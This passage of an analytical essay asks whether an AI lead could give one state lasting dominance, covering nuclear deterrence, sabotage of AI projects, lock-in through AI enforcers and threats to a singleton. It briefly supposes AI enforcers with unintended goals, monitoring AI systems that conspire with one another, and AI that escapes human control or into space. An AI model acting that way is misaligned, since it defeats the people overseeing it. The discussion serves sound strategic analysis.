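Pimpale assumes that only mental work is automated, and even a tenfold saving is a lot to expect from that. If manual labour and materials make up 20% of the cost of a missile, free design and management would make it only five times cheaper. The two rocket companies he uses as examples spend 31% to 51% of their money on production, including bought-in parts. He replies that the price of many parts mostly reflects design and testing. A device that satellites use to work out their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only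 a few thousand. The savings would therefore have to spread through the whole supply chain.

### Why a rival might stay hidden

Critics of the idea that AI will expose nuclear forces point out that the side hiding them will respond. It could broadcast recordings of submarines, jam sensors, or use its own underwater drones to guard its submarines' patrol areas. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who has studied these measures and countermeasures and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

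AI may help the side that is hiding more than the side that is searching. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's view that AI could improve military deception so much that it becomes a "fog of war machine". The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

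These arguments are strongest when the rival has time to respond. The hiding side needs only a few of its weapons to survive, so it may manage with much weaker AI than the searching side. But it still has to build the decoys and drones before the attack. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff, which is the case Aschenbrenner is writing about, could change the conclusion. Their disagreement is therefore partly about how AI will develop, as well as about submarines.

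The leader's government would also have to trust its new technology. Lalwani imagines telling the US president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might reasonably ask how anyone had checked. The leader could test its sensors on its own submarines, but it couldn't test the whole attack on China without starting a war.

A disarming capability is also awkward to use as a threat. To make demands without attacking, the leader has to convince its rival that it can find all of the rival's weapons. If it proves this by revealing their locations, the rival will move them and look for the weakness that exposed them. A missile defence is easier to demonstrate, because the rival can know that it exists without knowing how to get past it.

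Rodriguez, the interviewer, also summarises her guests' warning that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if deterrence holds. Governments that fear their nuclear weapons are vulnerable might build more of them, adopt riskier policies and leave themselves less time to decide whether an alarm is real. A leader in AI could therefore provoke a nuclear war even if it failed to gain supremacy.

### A rival that is only slightly behind

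A leader's rivals are likely to have advanced AI of their own. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, describes AI progress as a series of numbered levels and suggests that dominance may depend on the distance between rivals. AI at level 30 might overwhelm a country at level 15 but not one at level 29. The paper considers this at least as plausible as what advocates of racing seem to assume, which is that at some level, AI can defeat anyone who has not yet reached it.

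If each level takes two months, a rival six months behind is three levels behind. The leader would have to advance a level every 12 days for a six-month lead to amount to 15 levels. Chinese developers have mostly trailed American ones by four to eight months, so a superintelligence that could easily defeat the armed forces of 2026 might still be fairly evenly matched with the Chinese AI of its own time.

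A small gap could still be dangerous, because some advances may bring a sudden jump in military power, as the atomic bomb did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim only that nobody has shown that AI must bring such a jump. They cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied how earlier general-purpose technologies affected armed forces and doubt that a lead in AI would quickly produce military dominance. A country with excellent drone designs, for example, would still have to manufacture the drones in large numbers.

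*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, takes the opposite view. It assumes that whoever first builds AGI (AI that matches humans at nearly all mental tasks) and keeps control of it will dominate everyone else completely. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π

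Here *I* is the loss from acting, π is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal, and *D* is the damage if the strike fails. Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. With a 50% chance of success, the prize has to be worth at least 102. At 90% the figure falls to about 12, and at 99% to about 2.

The paper argues that nothing similar holds back the competitors in an AGI race because the loser cannot retaliate, an assumption that analysts of submarines and missile defence dispute. But a losing state would still have its missiles after its rival builds AGI. The leader would still have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power, so the nuclear formula should apply until AI has brought π close to 1.

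### Why a rival might act first

A rival that expects to lose its deterrent might attack while it still has one. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They conclude that a state racing to build it gives its rivals a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. Rivals might consider a limited attack on data centres or chip factories less dangerous than permanent subjection, even at some risk of nuclear war.

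They think a state could avoid this danger in only three situations:

- Its rivals don't understand how important superintelligence is. But then they aren't racing, and the state has much less reason to race.
- Its rivals don't know how far it has got. This would take extraordinary secrecy, since large projects are hard to hide.
- Its rivals think they might win. The race must then be very close, which leaves the leader no time to spend on safety.

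Espionage doesn't remove the dilemma. If rivals can steal the leader's work, they may keep up, and the leader gains little. If they can't, they have more reason to use force.

History gives this argument mixed support. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but neither country attacked had nuclear weapons. American officials discussed attacking the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s and the Chinese one in the 1960s, and decided against it both times. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that a strike on American or Chinese data centres would be an attack on a nuclear power. It adds that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and argues that a government would be most likely to take that risk again if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

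Katzke and Futerman don't think states are bound to race. They describe the situation as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In the more familiar *prisoner's dilemma*, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. The table shows the value Katzke and Futerman assign to each outcome for one state, where higher numbers are better.

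| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

With these values, if a state thinks there is a chance *p* that the other will hold back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). The state should therefore hold back if *p* is greater than 1/9, or about 11%.

The result depends heavily on the payoffs assigned to each outcome. One table in *Against racing to AGI* gives a state 3 if both states hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other races. Racing is then never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the other state will race. Neither paper measured these values, but the example shows why inspections and other ways of building trust matter so much, and why a state that sees little danger in winning would probably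 race anyway.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of attacks on AI projects to maintain stability. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project. They could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. A state that expected this would have little reason to try.

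Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this is already the default, because sabotaging a large AI project is much easier than building one. To make it safer, they suggest that governments make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and allow some inspection of one another's projects.

*Against racing to AGI* takes the proposal seriously but raises several problems. The leading project might use its AI to find and repair weaknesses in its own software, and it would probably have excellent physical security. Cyberattacks have rarely done severe, well-targeted damage, even in wars between states skilled at them. If sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and carrying out the threat would become much more dangerous.

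A government could also attack a data centre because it wrongly believed the other side was training a dangerous system there, especially if the other side had begun to hide its work. Deterrence fails if the other government doesn't believe that superintelligence is dangerous or decisive, because it won't expect anyone to risk war over it.

Finally, sabotage may only delay progress. Researchers would keep improving algorithms and chips, so a project might eventually no longer need a large data centre that rivals could attack.

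Hendrycks and colleagues address the worry about escalation partly by making physical attacks the last resort. They also argue that sabotage would cost less than an all-out race and be more likely to succeed. In a later article, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend deterrence on the grounds that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Their argument is a good reason not to rely on promises, but it doesn't show that a government could recognise the right moment to attack.

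Delaying the leader could still help a rival prevent a singleton. If the leader is six months ahead and sabotage sets it back four months, its lead shrinks to two. But the leader can sabotage too, and may be better at it because it has better AI. If the leader is set back four months and sets its rival back eight, its lead grows from six months to ten. The threat of sabotage should therefore protect a rival most while it is still close behind.

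### Whether a leader could reassure its rivals

A leader worried about such attacks might try to convince its rivals that it would never use its advantage to destroy them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could do this. They are unsure whether AI could ever give one state a decisive strategic advantage, but point out that rivals might attack merely because they feared it would.

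Any state can make a promise, so a credible one must be backed by something a state bent on domination would be unwilling to copy. Large payments up front don't work, because such a state gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack while it is still vulnerable, so it would pay just as readily. A penalty for breaking the promise is better in principle, but supremacy might be worth more than any penalty the United States would agree to. Rivals might also trust the current president but fear the next one, or fear what overwhelming power would do to either.

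Patell and Guest suggest several measures. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert action. The government could appoint officials known for restraint. None of these would stop a determined president, but each would make a surprise attack somewhat harder to arrange.

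The bolder proposals would limit what the United States could do. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. It could also build weapons that physically can't fire unless an enemy has attacked first. But losing the chips might matter little once AI had made the United States enormously rich, and an aggressive leader might seize them back. Rivals would also want proof that the United States had no weapons without the restriction, and it would be reluctant to let them look.

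Reassurance is more promising if rivals are already unsure that they are in danger. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give one state a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would be that state, and a 50% chance that it would use the advantage to destroy the rival. Multiplying these gives a 12.5% chance that the rival is destroyed. If American restraint lowers only the last figure, to 20%, the total falls to 5%. The rival might then see war as the greater risk.

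Restraint also makes a singleton less likely, at least one that a single state imposes by force, because a leader that made itself unable to attack its rivals would give up part of what it needs to stop them from catching up.

### Old weapons, new targets

A weaker side can sometimes use much older equipment to defeat an advanced weapon. On 27 March 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, a Yugoslav missile battery shot down an American F-117, the first aircraft designed around stealth. The battery used the S-125, a Soviet missile system from the early 1960s. F-117s had flown about 1,300 missions in the Gulf War without a loss.

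The crew needed no technological breakthrough. Stealth makes an aircraft harder to see on radar but not invisible, and the F-117's shape worked less well against the long wavelengths of the battery's old search radar. The Americans had been flying similar routes from night to night, so the crew had a good idea where to look. They kept moving their equipment, and they switched on their targeting radar only briefly because NATO aircraft hunted for its signals.

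The loss fits Wu's point that rivals can counter a technology they can't match. They may only need a condition in which it works badly and an enemy who becomes predictable.

However, the loss hardly affected the war. NATO flew about 38,000 missions in 78 days and lost only two crewed aircraft to enemy fire. Yugoslavia then accepted its terms. The same kind of missile also missed far more often than it hit, so the case doesn't show that old equipment will usually beat new. Aschenbrenner himself thinks a country that fell behind in stealth alone could make up for it elsewhere.

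How much a single failure matters depends on what the leader is trying to do. NATO could keep bombing after losing an F-117, but if a state tried to disarm a nuclear power and missed one submarine, that submarine might destroy several of the attacker's cities.

Rivals can also make a disarming attack harder by acting together. Nine states have nuclear weapons, so a nuclear-armed leader would face up to eight other arsenals. If it had a 95% chance of disarming each one, and the chances were independent, it would disarm all eight only 66% of the time. Some of the eight might be its allies, and others might submit after seeing what happened to the first. But allies might grow nervous about a leader that no longer needed them.

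Coalitions also have weaknesses. Each member would prefer another to take the risk of standing up to the leader. The leader can also offer some members a good deal, such as the share in the benefits of AI that Aschenbrenner proposes. States without nuclear weapons would have to trust that a nuclear-armed partner would risk its own cities for them.

### What would have to work the first time

Many new technologies could help a leader win even after failing several times. The leader could redesign a drone that the enemy shoots down, replace a factory robot that breaks, or try another way into a computer network. Even an imperfect missile defence could be useful against a rival with few missiles, and the leader could improve it in peacetime.

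If the leader attacked a nuclear power, its technology for finding the rival's hidden forces would have to work the first time. So would any weapons meant to destroy those forces all at once, and any method of cutting them off from their commanders. A partial failure would leave the rival with surviving weapons, proof of the leader's intentions and very little left to lose. Missile defence would also have to work the first time if the leader counted on it to stop the surviving weapons.

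The leader's method of controlling a superintelligence might also have to work the first time. If the AI is strong enough to defeat every army on Earth, the leader can't count on its own army to correct a mistake.

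## Could the lead last indefinitely?

Suppose everything does work the first time. One actor has disarmed or outgrown its rivals, its AI obeys it, and nobody alive can challenge it. It is now a singleton, but it stays one only while it can prevent new threats. Over a long enough period, even a small yearly risk adds up to a large one. An actor with a 0.1% chance of losing its position each year has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000.

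*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) similarly argues that a pattern of civilisations repeatedly rising and collapsing is certain to end eventually, unless the chance of breaking out of it falls towards zero quickly enough. By the same reasoning, a singleton can last indefinitely only if it becomes safer as it ages. If its risk of falling is 10% in the first century and halves in each century after that, it has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

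### Out-inventing rivals or stopping them

A dominant actor could rely on staying ahead while letting everyone else do research. It would start with most of the world's laboratories and computers, but a single discovery it missed, in any field, might end its dominance.

A leader that can stop its rivals from advancing does not need to keep inventing to stay ahead. If it has the technology of 2060 and holds everyone else at the level of 2030, it can still be 30 years ahead a century later without inventing anything more.

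To keep its lead indefinitely, the leader has to know what everyone else is doing. Bostrom considers what it would take for humanity to give up technological development permanently. A ban would have to cover every country and underground movement and last for tens of thousands of years. He adds that worldwide surveillance or mind control might themselves transform human life. A dominant actor has an easier task in one respect, because it can use force and doesn't need everyone to agree.

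A leader can block rivals' research most easily when it requires something rare and conspicuous, as nuclear weapons require plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced AI currently requires huge numbers of chips, but that may change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard falls about threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years and two in ten. Inspectors who began by watching a few hundred data centres would eventually have to search people's homes. The leader could slow this trend by stopping other people's research on algorithms, but it would then have to monitor what researchers work on and share, as well as who has chips.

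Biological research is also hard to police. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments understood its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. But they had no right to inspect Soviet laboratories, and a dominant actor could insist on inspections.

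A leader that practises denial still has to decide whether to continue its own research. If it does, it keeps creating secrets that someone could steal. If it freezes technology everywhere, including in its own laboratories, its surveillance stops improving while the people who want to evade it keep learning by trial and error.

### When there is little left to invent

A leader that kept inventing might eventually run out of important things to invent. It would then have reached *technological maturity*, a state in which a civilisation has nearly every capability that physics allows.

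Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture* gives a reason to expect such a state. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where people pour determines which corners fill first, but the whole box fills if they keep pouring.

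The conjecture is about capabilities, so a follower would not have to reproduce the leader's designs. It could reach the same capability by another route, or wait until general progress made the original route easy.

Suppose, for example, that each side closes half its remaining distance to the limit every ten years, and the follower is 20 years behind.

| Year | Leader (% of the limit) | Follower (% of the limit) | Gap (percentage points) |
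|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| 10 | 87.5 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 20 | 93.8 | 75 | 18.8 |
| 50 | 99.2 | 96.9 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 99.98 | 99.90 | 0.07 |

The head start is still 20 years at the end, but the capability gap has almost vanished. During a takeoff, the same head start would make the gap grow. Near the limit, further invention adds little, so the leader's supremacy must by then depend on its resources, its position or its power to stop the follower from working.

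Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of research would produce it. Or people might simply never develop it, even though research in general continued. He thinks most difficulties only cause delay, because people can divide the work into steps that are each feasible. The exception would be an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and whose parts nobody can test separately. If a leader obtained such a system, perhaps by luck, a follower might never match it.

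Other thinkers deny that invention has an end. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that knowledge can grow without limit and that people will always be near the start of the process. The economist Paul Romer has emphasised how many combinations of existing things remain untried. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten of the hundred or so chemical elements, even ignoring proportions, temperatures and shapes.

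But even an endless supply of inventions might not keep adding to the singleton's advantage. Many of those combinations would be useless or would do the same job about equally well, and physics limits how well any of them can do it. A heat engine working between 1,600°C and 15°C can turn at most about 85% of its heat into work. The best gas-fired power stations already manage about 64%, so no invention could improve on them by more than about a third at those temperatures.

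Deutsch's view is more plausible for strategy and deception, where the value of a new method depends on what the opponent expects. A leader might keep finding new tricks forever, although its rivals might too.

Nobody knows how far away technological maturity is. If it is 10,000 years off, a leader could stay ahead for longer than recorded history by out-inventing its rivals. If AI makes research thousands of times faster, maturity could come within a few decades. An intelligence explosion might therefore create an enormous technological lead but also make such leads stop mattering sooner.

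### Claiming the resources of space

A leader could use a temporary lead to acquire something that its rivals can't invent. In his Forethought essay, Tom Davidson suggests the resources of the solar system. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so almost all of it is unclaimed. If a country that produced 90% of the world's output claimed 90% of these resources, it would keep its nine-to-one advantage even after everyone else had matched its technology.

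Davidson leaves open whether a country with a modest advantage would win nearly everything. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources in space, especially if other countries saw what was at stake and resisted. Its lead would then persist but not grow. But if whoever arrives first has a big advantage, the same country might end up with more than 90%.

Whether the lead could last indefinitely is hard to settle, as a simple example shows. Suppose two actors send out the same number of self-copying machines, one actor starting before the other, and both populations double at the same rate until they have used up all the material. Each actor's final share of the material then depends on how many times the leader's machines double before the follower starts.

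| Doublings before the follower starts | Leader's final share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

With a one-year head start, the leader would get two-thirds of the material if the machines doubled in number every year, and practically all of it if they doubled every month. Nobody knows how fast they would double, because nobody has built such machines.

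*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the EA Forum, expects the first mover to have a large advantage. It considers a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of solar panels orbiting the Sun, whose power would be used to mine asteroids and make more panels. In the essay's illustration, the collecting area grows about 80-fold in four years, so a rival that noticed only then would have to spend $40 billion to match a project that began with $500 million. The first mover might also shade its rival's panels by placing its own closer to the Sun.

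These figures are guesses, and the essay's readers challenged them. One agreed that a year's delay would be decisive, but thought that for this reason nobody able to start would wait that long. Another pointed out that most of the technology doesn't exist, and that developing it would take a programme larger than Apollo, which would be impossible to hide. The essay itself gives only a 20% chance that someone could disguise the early stages as ordinary asteroid mining, even briefly. Davidson suggested in the comments that growth on Earth might produce a decisive advantage before space mattered.

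The rocket industry offers some evidence of a first-mover advantage. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) describes a "winner-takes-most market" for reusable rockets, in which each successful mission makes SpaceX faster and cheaper. However, a large share of the launch market does not give a company control of space, because a competitor with worse rockets can still reach orbit.

Rivals can also attack technologies they can't match. The Space Review describes a Russian-Chinese plan to counter SpaceX's Starlink satellites by jamming them, hacking them and shooting them down faster than the company could launch replacements. A leader's solar panels might be just as vulnerable.

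The leader could try to keep rivals out of space. It could crudely fill Earth's orbit with debris, but Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that even 100 Starship loads would stop a well-resourced actor, because shielding helps a great deal. Guarding every launch site on Earth would work better, but this is again a form of denial, and a leader that wanted space to secure its position might need to have secured Earth already.

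### How goals could outlast the people who set them

Even unlimited resources can't stop a regime from changing its aims. Founders die, their successors want different things, and officials stop believing in the cause. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky discusses *lock-in*, the idea that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years. He describes his earlier treatment of it as hand-wavy and admits he had no in-depth technical report to support it.

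Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman attempted a more thorough case in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), arguing that AI as capable as humans would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and to build institutions that pursued them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. According to *What is lock-in?*, Riedel considers values locked in if a singleton run by such AI holds them and they don't change.

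Their argument starts with storage. A computer can keep many copies of a file, compare them regularly and correct any copy that differs from the majority, whereas stone wears away and scribes make mistakes. Suppose there are 21 copies, checked once a year, and each bit (a single 0 or 1) has a 0.1% chance of flipping in any given copy between checks. The majority will be wrong about a bit only if that bit flips in at least 11 copies in the same year. If the copies fail independently, the chance that a one-terabyte file contains even one uncorrected error after a million years is less than one in 300 million.

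Storing a text perfectly does not guarantee that its meaning will last, because people can reinterpret it without changing its words. In 1896 the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection allowed racial segregation. In 1954 it held that the same words forbade segregation in public schools. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a regime could store minds as well as texts, such as an AI that understood the founders' intentions or a detailed computer emulation of a founder's brain. Whenever a dispute arose, the regime could start a fresh copy and ask what the founders would have wanted.

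AI could also handle enforcement. Human soldiers and police grow old, and they may refuse orders or join a revolt. An AI system need not age, and the regime could compare it with the stored original and replace it if its goals had shifted. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, only an outside force would be likely to stop it.

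The argument is about what would be feasible, and it assumes that somebody knows how to give an AI the intended goals. It also barely covers how one actor would gain this position against opposition. If both problems were solved, a singleton could plausibly achieve the falling risk of failure that permanence requires, because each copy and each independent check would make the next failure less likely.

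### Stagnation without competitors

A regime that perfectly preserves its founders' goals will also preserve their mistakes. In his note on singletons, Bostrom lists several ways the outside world corrects a failing state. Better-run states may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, foreign technology may gradually reach it, and its reformers can point to more successful societies. The subjects of a bad singleton would have none of these remedies, because there would be no outside world.

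Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns came fairly close to these conditions. From the 1630s the government severely restricted foreign trade and travel, and it kept gunmaking under tight control. The country had more than two centuries of internal peace, but it fell behind in military technology. American warships arrived in 1853 and forced Japan to open its ports, and the shogunate fell in 1868.

The shogunate might have lasted much longer if there had been no America. Without competitors, a badly run regime can survive indefinitely. Stagnation is therefore a strong argument that life under a singleton could be terrible, but a much weaker one that the singleton would fall. Bostrom's paper on humanity's future similarly describes a very stable political system that uses surveillance to preserve the status quo and does not advance its technology.

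Stagnation would still be dangerous if circumstances changed. Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky about sudden jumps in AI, has argued that large, complicated systems tend to rot. As people keep adjusting a program or an organisation to new conditions, it becomes harder to adjust again, until starting over is easier. In a competitive economy, new firms replace the ones that have rotted. A singleton has no replacement, so it might be unable to adapt to a new disease or a technical failure.

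A singleton could prepare for this by encouraging variety inside its borders. Bostrom suggests that a good one might maintain many different societies, and that a superintelligent one might use artificial evolution to generate new ideas. But giving these societies more freedom to experiment would also make it more likely that one of them would produce a rival.

### Leaks, factions and heirs

Most authoritarian rulers who are forced from power lose it to people close to them. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who were removed unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and foreign intervention removed only 16. Technology that no outsider can match would not have saved most of these leaders. It would not have saved the Soviet Union either, which broke up in 1991 while it still had tens of thousands of nuclear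 weapons.

Insiders can also sell secret technology or use it to start a rival project. Succession causes a recurring crisis, because the next ruler may be weak or have different aims, and several candidates may each have some support in the army.

The usual reply is that a singleton could rely on far fewer people. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a conspirator would have hardly anyone to recruit. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and similar technologies could stop internal challenges from emerging. He also notes that wider use of cryptography could make some centralised singletons harder to form, since people could communicate without the authorities listening.

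Advanced medicine or brain emulation might solve the problem of succession by keeping the founder alive, but a person who lives for 1,000 years may change a great deal. The regime could undo such changes by restarting an emulation from an old copy, but the current ruler would then have a good reason to destroy that copy. If a ruler ran many copies of himself to govern different regions, the copies would have different experiences and might become separate factions.

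### Losing control of the enforcers

A regime that replaces its unreliable people with AI has no backup if the AI turns out to have unintended goals.

Error correction offers little protection against flaws that every copy shares. Taking a majority vote among 21 copies of a file protects it against random damage, but not against a mistake in the original, because all 21 copies contain that mistake. Identical systems also share the same weaknesses, so a single flaw like the one experts exploited in the Go program KataGo might let an opponent defeat all of a singleton's enforcers at once.

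The regime could reduce this danger by having several AI systems with different designs monitor one another, much as governments divide power between courts, police and armed forces. The systems would then be less likely to share a flaw. But they may interpret the founders' goals differently, which brings back the problem of factions, and systems clever enough to check one another may also be able to conspire.

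An AI that escaped human control might form a very stable singleton itself, so the risk of losing control is mainly a reason to doubt that a particular government or company could rule permanently.

### Cheap ways to destroy

Some inventions might make destruction so easy that a tiny group could threaten the leader. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks readers to imagine that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Luckily, nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but some future weapon, perhaps a biological one, may need neither.

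A group with such a weapon could demand to be left alone without having to defeat the singleton, as long as it could credibly threaten unacceptable damage, as nuclear powers can now. The singleton might still be by far the richest and strongest actor in the world, but it could no longer prevent threats to its supremacy.

The leader's best defense would be to discover the weapon first and watch for anyone making it. If technological maturity is possible, this gets easier with time, because a leader that knows every important technology also knows what to look for. It could also keep backups of its AI systems in many places, so that an attacker could do terrible damage without ending the regime. Ordinary people might support strict surveillance if they thought the alternative was a world where anyone could destroy a city.

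The surveillance would have to reach beyond Earth. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes a hostile AI that escapes into space and gathers enough resources to build a decisive weapon. Defenders who stayed on Earth might see it too late or lack the resources to stop it.

### Colonies too distant to supervise

A government on Earth could supervise the solar system reasonably well. A radio message takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars and about four hours to reach Neptune, far less than the months it took London to send orders to Australia in 1800. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so sending a question there and getting an answer would take over eight years.

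Supervision becomes hopeless at greater distances. If a colony 100 light years away rebelled, Earth would learn of it a century later. A fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would then need another 1,000 years to arrive. By then the colony would have had 1,100 years to arm itself, longer than the time since gunpowder weapons appeared.

The defender may also have an advantage in such a war. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that a star system could hold off an attack with about a fifth of the energy the attacker uses. The attacker can't know what defences its weapons will meet, and must wait decades or centuries to see whether the attack worked. The defender can repair damage with nearby material. Nobody has fought such a war, but if the ratio is roughly right, a central government could not hold distant colonies by force.

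Finnveden and colleagues' argument suggests a way around this. If the leader sent each colony out with AI enforcers that had exactly the leader's goals, Earth would not need to supervise the colonies. They might then act as parts of one agency even though they could rarely consult one another. But each colony would have to preserve those goals on its own for as long as it lasted. If each of a million colonies had an independent one in a million chance of departing from those goals, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did.

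The leader could avoid that risk by founding no colonies. It could send robots to collect material from nearby stars and bring it home, although they too would need to stay loyal for centuries without supervision. It would also have to stop everyone else from leaving, since a single ship that escaped could found an independent civilisation among the stars the leader had left empty.
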